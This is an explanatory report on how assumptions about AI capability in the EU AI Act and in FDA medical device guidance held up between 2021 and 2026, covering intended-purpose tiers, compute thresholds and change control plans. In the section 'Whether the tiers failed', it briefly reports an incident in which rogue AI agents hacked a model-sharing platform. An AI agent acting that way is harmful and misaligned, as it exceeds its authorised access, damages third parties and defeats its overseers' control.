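# How capability assumptions in AI laws held up as frontier models advanced

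## What it means for a law to assume something about AI capability

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to settle which systems it covers, who is responsible for them and from what point, and its drafters cannot decide these things without some view of what AI can do. For example, drafters who believe that each system does one job will sort systems by job, while those who think the largest models are the dangerous ones will look for a way to measure size. A *capability premise* is an assumption, stated or implied, about what AI systems can or cannot do, on which a legal rule depends.

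An assumption about AI capability can go out of date while a bill is still being negotiated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators and that the treatment of general-purpose AI became one of the most controversial parts of the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after it was proposed.

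### Models, training and weights

A *model* is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces text. In *training*, a developer starts with arbitrary parameter values and repeatedly adjusts them using a large amount of example data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and strengthens particular skills, such as writing code.

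*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on much less data, to change its behavior or abilities. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, in which a computer applies the weights to someone's question without changing them.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, which makes the model *open-weight*. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or fine-tune it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

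### Where the premise sits in a legal text

Sometimes a law's assumption about AI capability is part of a definition. Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition works if generality separates one group of models from the rest and if a provider can tell which group its model belongs to. The second condition is doubtful, since the European Commission conceded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the definition contains no specific criteria and that a precise list of the capabilities such a model must have was not feasible.

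A law that lists uses makes a different assumption, that each AI system has a use its maker can name before selling it. The EU's drafters relied on this when they sorted AI applications into tiers of risk. It was a fair description of older AI. Gstrein and colleagues recall that developers of task-specific models needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task, and that a model which detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly worse on similar scans from another. But a chatbot that can both draft letters and debug software has no single use to look up in the list.

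A law can also make an assumption about capability by setting a numerical threshold. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", the risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. This threshold assumes that the amount of computation spent on training tracks what the model can do.

A legal duty can presume that something is technically possible. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content. This presumes that they know what went into the model, and a stricter reading might presume that they can also remove it. The European Commission did not adopt the stricter reading for models already on the market before August 2025. Their providers need not retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, where this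 is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such gap.

Finally, a law can assume something about capability in when its duties begin. Article 3(63) leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The drafters in effect assumed that a model does not need this kind of supervision until other people can access it. But they made an exception for models with systemic risk. Providers must notify the European Commission of these while still developing them, as its *General FAQ* explains.

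### Counting the computation

Of all these premises the one about numbers needs some arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one step such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training needs for each token. The computer uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to run the model forwards and get a prediction. It uses about four more to work backwards and find out how each parameter should change.

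The largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute but has little more than twice as many parameters, so most of the difference comes from the amount of training data.

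The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives it as the standard approximation but sets P to the number of active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. A provider can instead estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other, so long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 could have a true figure above or below the 10^25 threshold.

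Training compute doesn't measure a model's size either. The Commission set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to indicate which models count as general-purpose, and published figures for eight small models to justify it. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters falls above it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on far more text (about 36 trillion tokens, working backwards from the compute formula, against 3.3 trillion). These figures don't show whether the smaller model is also more general. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but prefers it because providers can calculate it fairly easily.

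### Five ways a premise can fail

Lawyers usually use the term *trigger* for the condition that brings a system, model or company under a rule. *Over-inclusion* happens when a trigger catches something the rule was not meant for. The 10^23 line is a clear example, which the Commission worked through in advance. A model meets the Commission's criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets both conditions, and so does one that only composes songs. Neither is general-purpose in any ordinary sense, and the Commission excludes both because they can perform only a narrow set of tasks. This exclusion is sensible, but it requires someone to judge how general a model is, which the compute threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

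*Under-inclusion* is the opposite error, in which a trigger misses cases the rule was meant to cover. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a developer might train a future model with a fraction of the threshold compute and still reach abilities far beyond those the threshold was supposed to catch. The Commission's guidelines make an exception here too, since a model below the 10^23 threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is capable enough. But a provider that benefits from being below the threshold has little reason to disclose that its model falls under the exception.

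A law can also cover the right system but put the *duty on the wrong actor*. Suppose a firm sells a recruitment tool built on another company's model. If the law makes the firm answer for the training data, the firm is responsible for something it never saw. The EU addressed this by requiring model developers to supply documentation to the companies that build on their models. A law can also wrongly place the duty on the model's developer. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic gives its model Claude access to external tools and databases, making it far better at programming without any further training. Anthropic did this to its own model, but if an outside company adds the tools, a law that covers only the original developer puts the duty on the wrong party.

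*Duties at the wrong moment* come from mistakes about when a model becomes capable or dangerous. A test required only before release comes too late if the developer has already been using the model internally for sensitive work. The same test may come too early if fine-tuning or new tools after release let the model do things that no tester saw.

The remaining failure is a duty nobody can perform. Unlearning is the obvious candidate, at least where a developer has lost track of its data. A duty to establish what a model can do is a less obvious one, because it requires tests hard enough to find the model's limit, and evaluators sometimes run out of such tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has marked any result above 16 hours on its main set of tasks as unreliable. A developer can still run the tests, but it may be unable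 to learn from them what the law requires it to establish.

One false assumption can cause several of these failures at once. If drafters wrongly assume that every AI system has one purpose, their law may not cover general-purpose models at all, and may put the duties for such a model on whichever small company first gives it a specific purpose.

### Failed premises and other kinds of trouble

Many problems with AI laws have nothing to do with AI capability. One way to identify them is to imagine that every company complied fully and on time, and that the regulator had all the staff it wanted. If the rule would still miss its target, one of its premises is probably wrong. Otherwise, the cause was enforcement or timing.

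The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that ignored its duties in the autumn of 2025 without being fined would expose a gap in the timetable, but this would not be evidence that the drafters had misjudged what models can do. Political opposition is equally weak evidence of such a misjudgment. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the states that challenged the European Parliament's position in the autumn of 2023, and the last round of talks took 36 hours, but governments resist rules for many reasons.

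The separation is not always so clean. If a regulator postpones a duty because no one has worked out how to carry it out, the delay results from a failed premise. Complaints are also a poor guide to whether an assumption has failed. Companies object to a law that covers too much but have little reason to object to one that covers too little, so a law can miss most of what it was written for without any complaint from industry.

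### What frontier models could do, 2021 to 2026

Whether a premise was reasonable depends on when it was written. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, and METR has tried to put such models, going back to 2019, on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the "time horizon", which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to do them. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

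| Date | Model | METR's estimate, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| Late 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

METR has enlarged its set of tasks more than once, so these measurements did not all use the same tasks. METR (2026) also left GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of one re-measurement because they would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

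Test scores show how models improved in the middle of the period. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-3.5 Turbo (a later version of the model behind the first ChatGPT) scored 30.8%, not much better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scored 59.4% in the same comparison, which Meta published with Llama 3. The two models scored 68% and 92% on short programming problems. Later in 2024, OpenAI trained a model, o1, to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the questions, compared with 48% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

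The main source for late 2026 is METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The work-week figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months come from The Information's reporting on it, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that exercise, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

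Models also look less capable on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task their models can finish four times out of five. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart at the same success rate gave estimates 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

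Both sets of figures matter for legislation, but they are relevant to different assumptions. A drafter worried about someone using a model to break into computer networks should look at the longer figures, because an attacker who fails can try again. A drafter deciding whether a clerk may send out a model's work without reading it needs the shorter ones.

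## The EU's 2021 plan to sort AI systems by intended purpose

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems into tiers by the use their makers intended. Over the next three years, legislators tried several ways to cover systems with no particular intended use, and in 2026 the Commission was still working out how to do this.

### How the 2021 proposal worked

EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) records that the European Council, made up of the member states' heads of government, had called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk. The European Commission responded with lists, which form the core of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

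The plan's top tier banned a short list of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. The next tier covered *high-risk systems*. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needed an independent check under EU law. It was also high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts.

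The draft placed few or no duties on all other systems. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* gives chatbots as an example of a limited-risk system, whose provider only had to meet minimum transparency duties, mainly by making sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. The draft put no duties on the tier below, which included spam filters and video games and made up the vast majority of AI systems, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*.

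High-risk systems carried much heavier obligations than those in the lower tiers. The *provider*, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, had to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, provide for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Before selling the system, it also had to complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure to show that the system met these requirements. Providers carried out this assessment themselves for nearly all the uses in Annex III, and only biometric systems might need an outside body to do it.

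Much therefore depended on a system's tier, and for Annex III the tier depended on the system's *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider's own documents therefore determine the intended purpose. If a company sold software for summarising contracts, the software was not a recruitment system, even if it would have summarised CVs well.

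### Where the idea came from

The Commission took this structure from EU product safety law. Under a 2008 framework, a law sets general safety requirements, European standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer checks its product and attaches the CE mark. Authorities inspect products already on sale. This approach works for toys, lifts and machinery because the manufacturer knows what it has made and what people will do with it.

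Intended purpose has an especially long history in medical device law, where the same object may or may not be regulated as a medical device, depending on what its manufacturer says it is for. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in 2012 in *Brain Products v BioSemi*. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical signals from the human brain, and a competitor argued that it needed certification as a medical device. The Court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if it could be used for one.

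That rule makes some sense for medical devices, because a manufacturer that disclaims medical use gives up much of the hospital market, and hospitals have their own reasons to buy certified equipment. But a chatbot company gives up very little by disclaiming recruitment, because employers will have the chatbot anyway.

Sorting by use also made sense because the drafters wanted a technology-neutral definition of AI, as the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* notes, and a list of uses doesn't depend on how a system works. A law that listed techniques would have become outdated much faster. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, belongs on a list of uses whether it counts keywords or runs a neural network.

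### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Recruitment is a convenient test because nobody disputes that it belongs in Annex III. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that scores applicants on linguistic and substantive criteria, then ranks them to determine who gets an interview. That system is plainly high-risk. If a software company built it for recruiters, the tiers work as intended, because the company chose the training data, knows what the scores are for, and can test whether they are accurate and fair.

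If an employer pastes two hundred applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them against a job description, the applicants face the same risk of unfair rejection, but the legal analysis under the 2021 draft fails almost immediately.

The chatbot's developer is its provider. The chatbot's instructions and advertising describe an assistant that drafts, summarises and answers questions. None of these uses is in Annex III, so the chatbot is not high-risk and the developer has only the transparency duty.

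Under Article 28 of the draft, anyone who changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk became its provider. The chatbot was not high-risk before the employer used it for recruitment, so this rule did not apply. An employer that built its own ranking tool on top of the model would probably have counted as a provider under the general definition, but one that only typed a request had not obviously developed anything. The chatbot had quite possibly become a recruitment system with no provider.

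The conformity assessment requires information about both the model and its use, and the drafters assumed that one company would have all of it. That isn't the case when an employer uses a developer's chatbot to screen job applicants. If the employer is treated as the provider, it must describe the training data, the design choices and the known limits of the system, but it has none of this information. Making the developer responsible instead would leave the assessment to a company that has never seen the job description, the applicants or the request the employer typed. The developer could test the chatbot on sample CVs, but it would have to do the same for exam marking, credit decisions, asylum claims and everything else in Annex III.

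### Repairs before ChatGPT

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, told the Commission that its draft did not deal adequately with systems that have many uses. That autumn, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier had to lower the risk. It saw a danger that all the responsibility would end up with the user if the parties could settle this by contract.

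The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, first proposed an answer in November 2021. Under a draft by the Slovenian presidency, selling a general-purpose AI system would not by itself bring the system under the regulation. Whoever gave it a regulated purpose would count as the provider. This closed the gap in Article 28 but placed the whole burden on the party with the least information, much as Belgium had feared.

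The French presidency took the opposite approach in May 2022, and the Czech presidency completed the work later that year. Under the Council's final position, a general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose had to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt later. A developer could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

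In September 2022, before the text was final, BSA, a trade association for software companies, led a joint statement urging the EU to leave out duties on general-purpose AI systems. The signatories argued that these duties would abandon the risk-based approach, because they would weigh heavily on a system whatever people used it for, and would harm open-source development. OpenAI made a similar case to EU officials that month in a paper that *TIME* published the following year. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use its abilities for high-risk purposes.

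The objection is right that a developer can't carry out a meaningful assessment for every employer, school and bank that might use its model, so the developer shouldn't bear the whole burden. But it is still the only party that knows how it trained the model, and the industry position would have let it keep that information to itself.

### ChatGPT and the chapter on models

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Until then, legislators could think of general-purpose AI as something that software companies bought and built into products. Now the public was using it directly for whatever they liked, with no company in between to define its purpose.

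The European Parliament took a different approach in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It put duties on developers of *foundation models*, its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Whatever a model's use, its developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check data sources, and document and register the model. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

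France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that November. They argued, as industry had in 2022, that the risk lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

The compromise of December 2023 kept the tiers for AI systems and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must meet basic documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 51 identifies models with systemic risk by their capabilities, with a presumption based on training compute.

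The 2024 Act also has a better rule for the employer. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of service may therefore leave the employer with a conformity assessment to complete and no right to the information it needs. The duties on model developers are more useful to a company building a recruitment product on a model than to an employer using a finished chatbot.

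### The 2026 guidance on broadly marketed systems

The Act required the Commission to explain, with examples, which systems are high-risk. It missed the original deadline of 2 February 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes, and published a draft on 19 May. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) directly addresses the problem of chatbots.

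Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable across many contexts and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. Its intended purpose is then "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, reads this as a warning to sellers of general-purpose systems and office assistants that contractual exclusions without substance will not protect them.

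"Intended purpose" originally referred to what a provider said its system was for. Paragraph 12 of the draft changes this considerably by treating a provider that says nothing specific as intending whatever the system can foreseeably do. The draft also repeats the Act's distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable *misuse*, which by definition lies outside the purpose. The two passages are consistent only if a foreseeable use counts as part of the purpose until the provider credibly rules it out, and as misuse after that.

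Sorting AI systems by intended purpose gives developers a reason to market them honestly, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is able to do the assessment. A developer that sells its chatbot for everything becomes the provider of a high-risk system in every Annex III area the chatbot could plausibly serve, with an accuracy requirement for each. A developer that convincingly excludes recruitment avoids the high-risk tier. If an employer ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway, Article 25 makes the employer the provider, and the exclusion may also have freed the developer from its duty to help. A more convincing exclusion therefore makes it more likely that the duty to assess the system falls on an employer that can't do it.

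The successive texts give these answers to the question of who is responsible when an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot:

| Text | Responsible party |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Possibly nobody |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | The employer |
| Council position, December 2022 | The employer, and also the developer unless it excludes high-risk uses in good faith |
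| Parliament position, June 2023 | The employer if it substantially modifies the system; the model's developer has separate duties |
| AI Act, 2024 | The employer if it changes the purpose; the model's developer has separate duties |
| Draft guidance, May 2026 | The developer, if it markets the chatbot broadly without consistent limits |

Paragraph 12 is still a draft and may change. The European Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether typing a request into a chatbot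 counts as changing its purpose.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of the high-risk duties yet applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the text in the Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, with signature on 8 July and publication on 24 July.

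The regulation gives late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons for the delay, so the delay does not prove that sorting by purpose had failed. It also applies just as much to a recruitment tool with one obvious purpose as to a chatbot. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

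The amendments' new definition of a safety component relies on purpose more explicitly than the earlier one. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. But the European Parliament and Council kept an alternative test, which covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property.

They also kept Article 25's division of responsibility, but specified that the original provider must give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can now be fined. The exemption for a provider that has ruled out high-risk use remains.

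The main departure from the 2021 plan is a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material, or if its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider never mentions nudity. For people who use these systems, the ban depends only on purpose.

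This arrangement suits general-purpose AI better than the tiers do. Users are responsible for their own intentions, which they know, and developers are responsible for what the system readily does and for its safeguards, which they can test. The ban covers only two kinds of output, so developers can test for them in advance. A similar rule covering every way of treating a job applicant unfairly would be much harder to write.

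### Whether the tiers failed

One view is that sorting by purpose did not work for general-purpose AI. Its supporters can point to the Act, which Parliament's research service now describes as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. They can argue that legislators would not have needed a second basis if the first had been enough.

AI systems can also cause harms unrelated to their intended purpose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned of more incidents like the one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No provider would list that use in its instructions, and adding entries to Annex III would not help. The 2021 draft treated systems with no listed use as posing little risk, which is false for the most capable models.

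The opposing view is that regulating by use was right and that the chapter on models departs from the risk-based approach. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), argued that the rules should concentrate on concrete high-risk applications rather than on the pre-trained model. The chapter does cover models that do no obvious harm. For example, the developer of a small language model used only to write poems may still have to document it and summarise its training data. An applicant who is ranked unfairly also suffers the same injury whether a chatbot or a dedicated tool did the ranking, which is a good reason to regulate the ranking.

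This second argument is strong for harms such as unfair hiring, lending or marking, where the use determines what is at stake. Every version of the Act kept recruitment on the list, and the 2026 amendments did not change Annex III. But the argument doesn't show that a law can do without duties on models. The employer, or the company that builds its software, needs to know how the model was made and where it fails, and only the model's developer has that information. The basic documentation duties are therefore better understood as supporting regulation by use than as departing from it. The duties for systemic risk do depart from it, and cases such as hacking by agents justify doing so.

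The drafters were right that ranking job applicants is risky whatever software does it, but they wrongly assumed that the maker of a system could say beforehand what it was for, and that whoever decided on the use would have the information to assess it. Neither the 2024 Act nor the draft guidance has fully fixed this, because both still treat one company as the provider of the high-risk system when the knowledge is divided between two.

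## US medical device guidance written for software that does not change

US medical device law, like the EU's tiers, depends on what a maker says its product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, also long assumed that software would stay the same after review. FDA proposed a way to relax this assumption in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The arrangement suits software that reads medical images but is much less suited to general language models, and by September 2026 FDA had not authorised any device built on one.

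### One review for a locked algorithm

All but the lowest-risk devices generally need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. A high-risk device needs full premarket approval. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can usually use a shorter procedure, the 510(k), by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the maker can apply through the De Novo route. Most AI devices have come through the 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

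FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Both simple and complex algorithms can meet this definition, from a look-up table to a neural network with fixed weights that labels X-rays as normal or abnormal.

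The AI devices that FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked, meaning that the software did not change with use. In principle, one review is enough for such a device. If the software finds 90% of fractures in a good test, hospitals that buy it years later get the same software that FDA assessed.

Developers can usually improve machine-learning software by training it on more data. Under FDA's existing guidance, a change that significantly affected a device's performance required a new submission, and FDA expected much retraining to fall under that rule. When it did, the maker had to go through another review or leave the worse version in use. *Adaptive* algorithms, which keep learning from new patient data, were even harder to regulate this way because the version in a hospital could soon differ from the one FDA had reviewed. FDA conceded that traditional device regulation "was not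 designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

### The predetermined change control plan

FDA's solution was to review planned changes together with the device. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes what it expects to change and how it will make and test each change. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later release any update that stays within it and need only keep a record. FDA also expected makers to monitor their devices in use and report periodically on updates.

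In 2019 FDA thought it might need new legal powers to accept makers' plans for future changes to their devices. It accepted the first plans as early as 2020 anyway, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress supplied the powers in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an accepted plan needs no new submission. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. A competitor claiming equivalence must compare its device with the version FDA reviewed, not a later update. Otherwise small changes could add up from one product to the next without FDA examining the total.

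FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the planned modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) add in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that plans are available in all three review routes and that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

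### An X-ray tool retrained on new hospital data

One of FDA's hypothetical examples from 2019 is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. If the tool does worse at a new group of hospitals with different scanners, its maker may want to retrain it on those hospitals' X-rays.

The maker collects X-rays that meet the plan's criteria, and experts mark whether each tube is in the right place. It reserves some of these images for testing and uses the rest to retrain the parts of the algorithm that the plan allows it to change. It then compares the old and new versions on the reserved images. If the new version meets the plan's targets, the maker updates its label, tells customers and releases it without going back to FDA. If not, the old version stays in use.

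The choice of target matters a great deal. Imagine that the reserved images include 100 misplaced tubes from the original hospitals and 100 from the new ones:

| Version | Found at original hospitals | Found at new hospitals | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80% |
| Retrained | 84 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 88% |

The retrained version is better overall but seems to be worse at the original hospitals. The maker could release it everywhere under a plan with only an overall target, but perhaps not under one with a target for each group. A fall of six cases in a hundred could be chance, so the plan also needs to specify the number of test cases and the statistical method. If the plan allows local updates, the maker might instead send the new version only to the new hospitals. FDA checks the plan once, in advance, and relies on the maker to follow it.

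FDA's 2019 examples also show where a plan stops. All of these devices are hypothetical:

| Device | Change | New FDA review? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube checker | More accurate after retraining | No |
| Feeding-tube checker | Also alerts nurses when highly confident | No, because the plan included this |
| Feeding-tube checker | Detects pneumonia | FDA may require it |
| Skin-lesion app for dermatologists | Works on two more smartphones | No |
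| Skin-lesion app for dermatologists | Goes directly to patients | FDA may require it |
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms | No |
| Intensive-care alarm | Predicts instability 15 minutes ahead | FDA may require it |

The pneumonia detector needs much the same development and testing methods as the original tool, but it has a new clinical task. The maker of the intensive-care alarm retrained it to detect more emergencies. The new version didn't detect more, but it could recognise them 15 minutes earlier. The plan didn't cover this change because nobody had anticipated it.

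Most makers still do not include a plan. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 had one. The continuously learning devices that prompted the 2019 paper had not arrived by 2024 either. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, notes that the agency had yet to authorise any "unlocked" AI device. In practice, the plan has let makers replace one locked version with another.

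### Why language models strain the plan

A change control plan works if the maker knows what its device is for, can foresee how it will change, and controls the changes. A company that builds a health assistant on someone else's language model may have trouble with all three.

The definition of "locked" already fits language models badly. A model's weights may be fixed, but the software that runs it usually chooses among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce this randomness, but FDA noted in 2024 that a slight change in the phrasing of a request can also produce a different answer. Two patients with the same complaint will rarely describe it in the same words, so they could still get different answers.

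The limits of the device's use are also hard to establish, because a generative model can go beyond the stated use without the maker changing it. FDA gives the example of an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because the risk is low. If the app runs on a generative model, it might recommend a different herb or drug, which is treatment advice that FDA would normally regulate. Likewise, software meant to summarise a medical appointment might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned.

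A generative device could also be ineligible for 510(k) clearance, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA thinks one would probably raise different safety questions from an older device with the same use, in which case the two would not be substantially equivalent.

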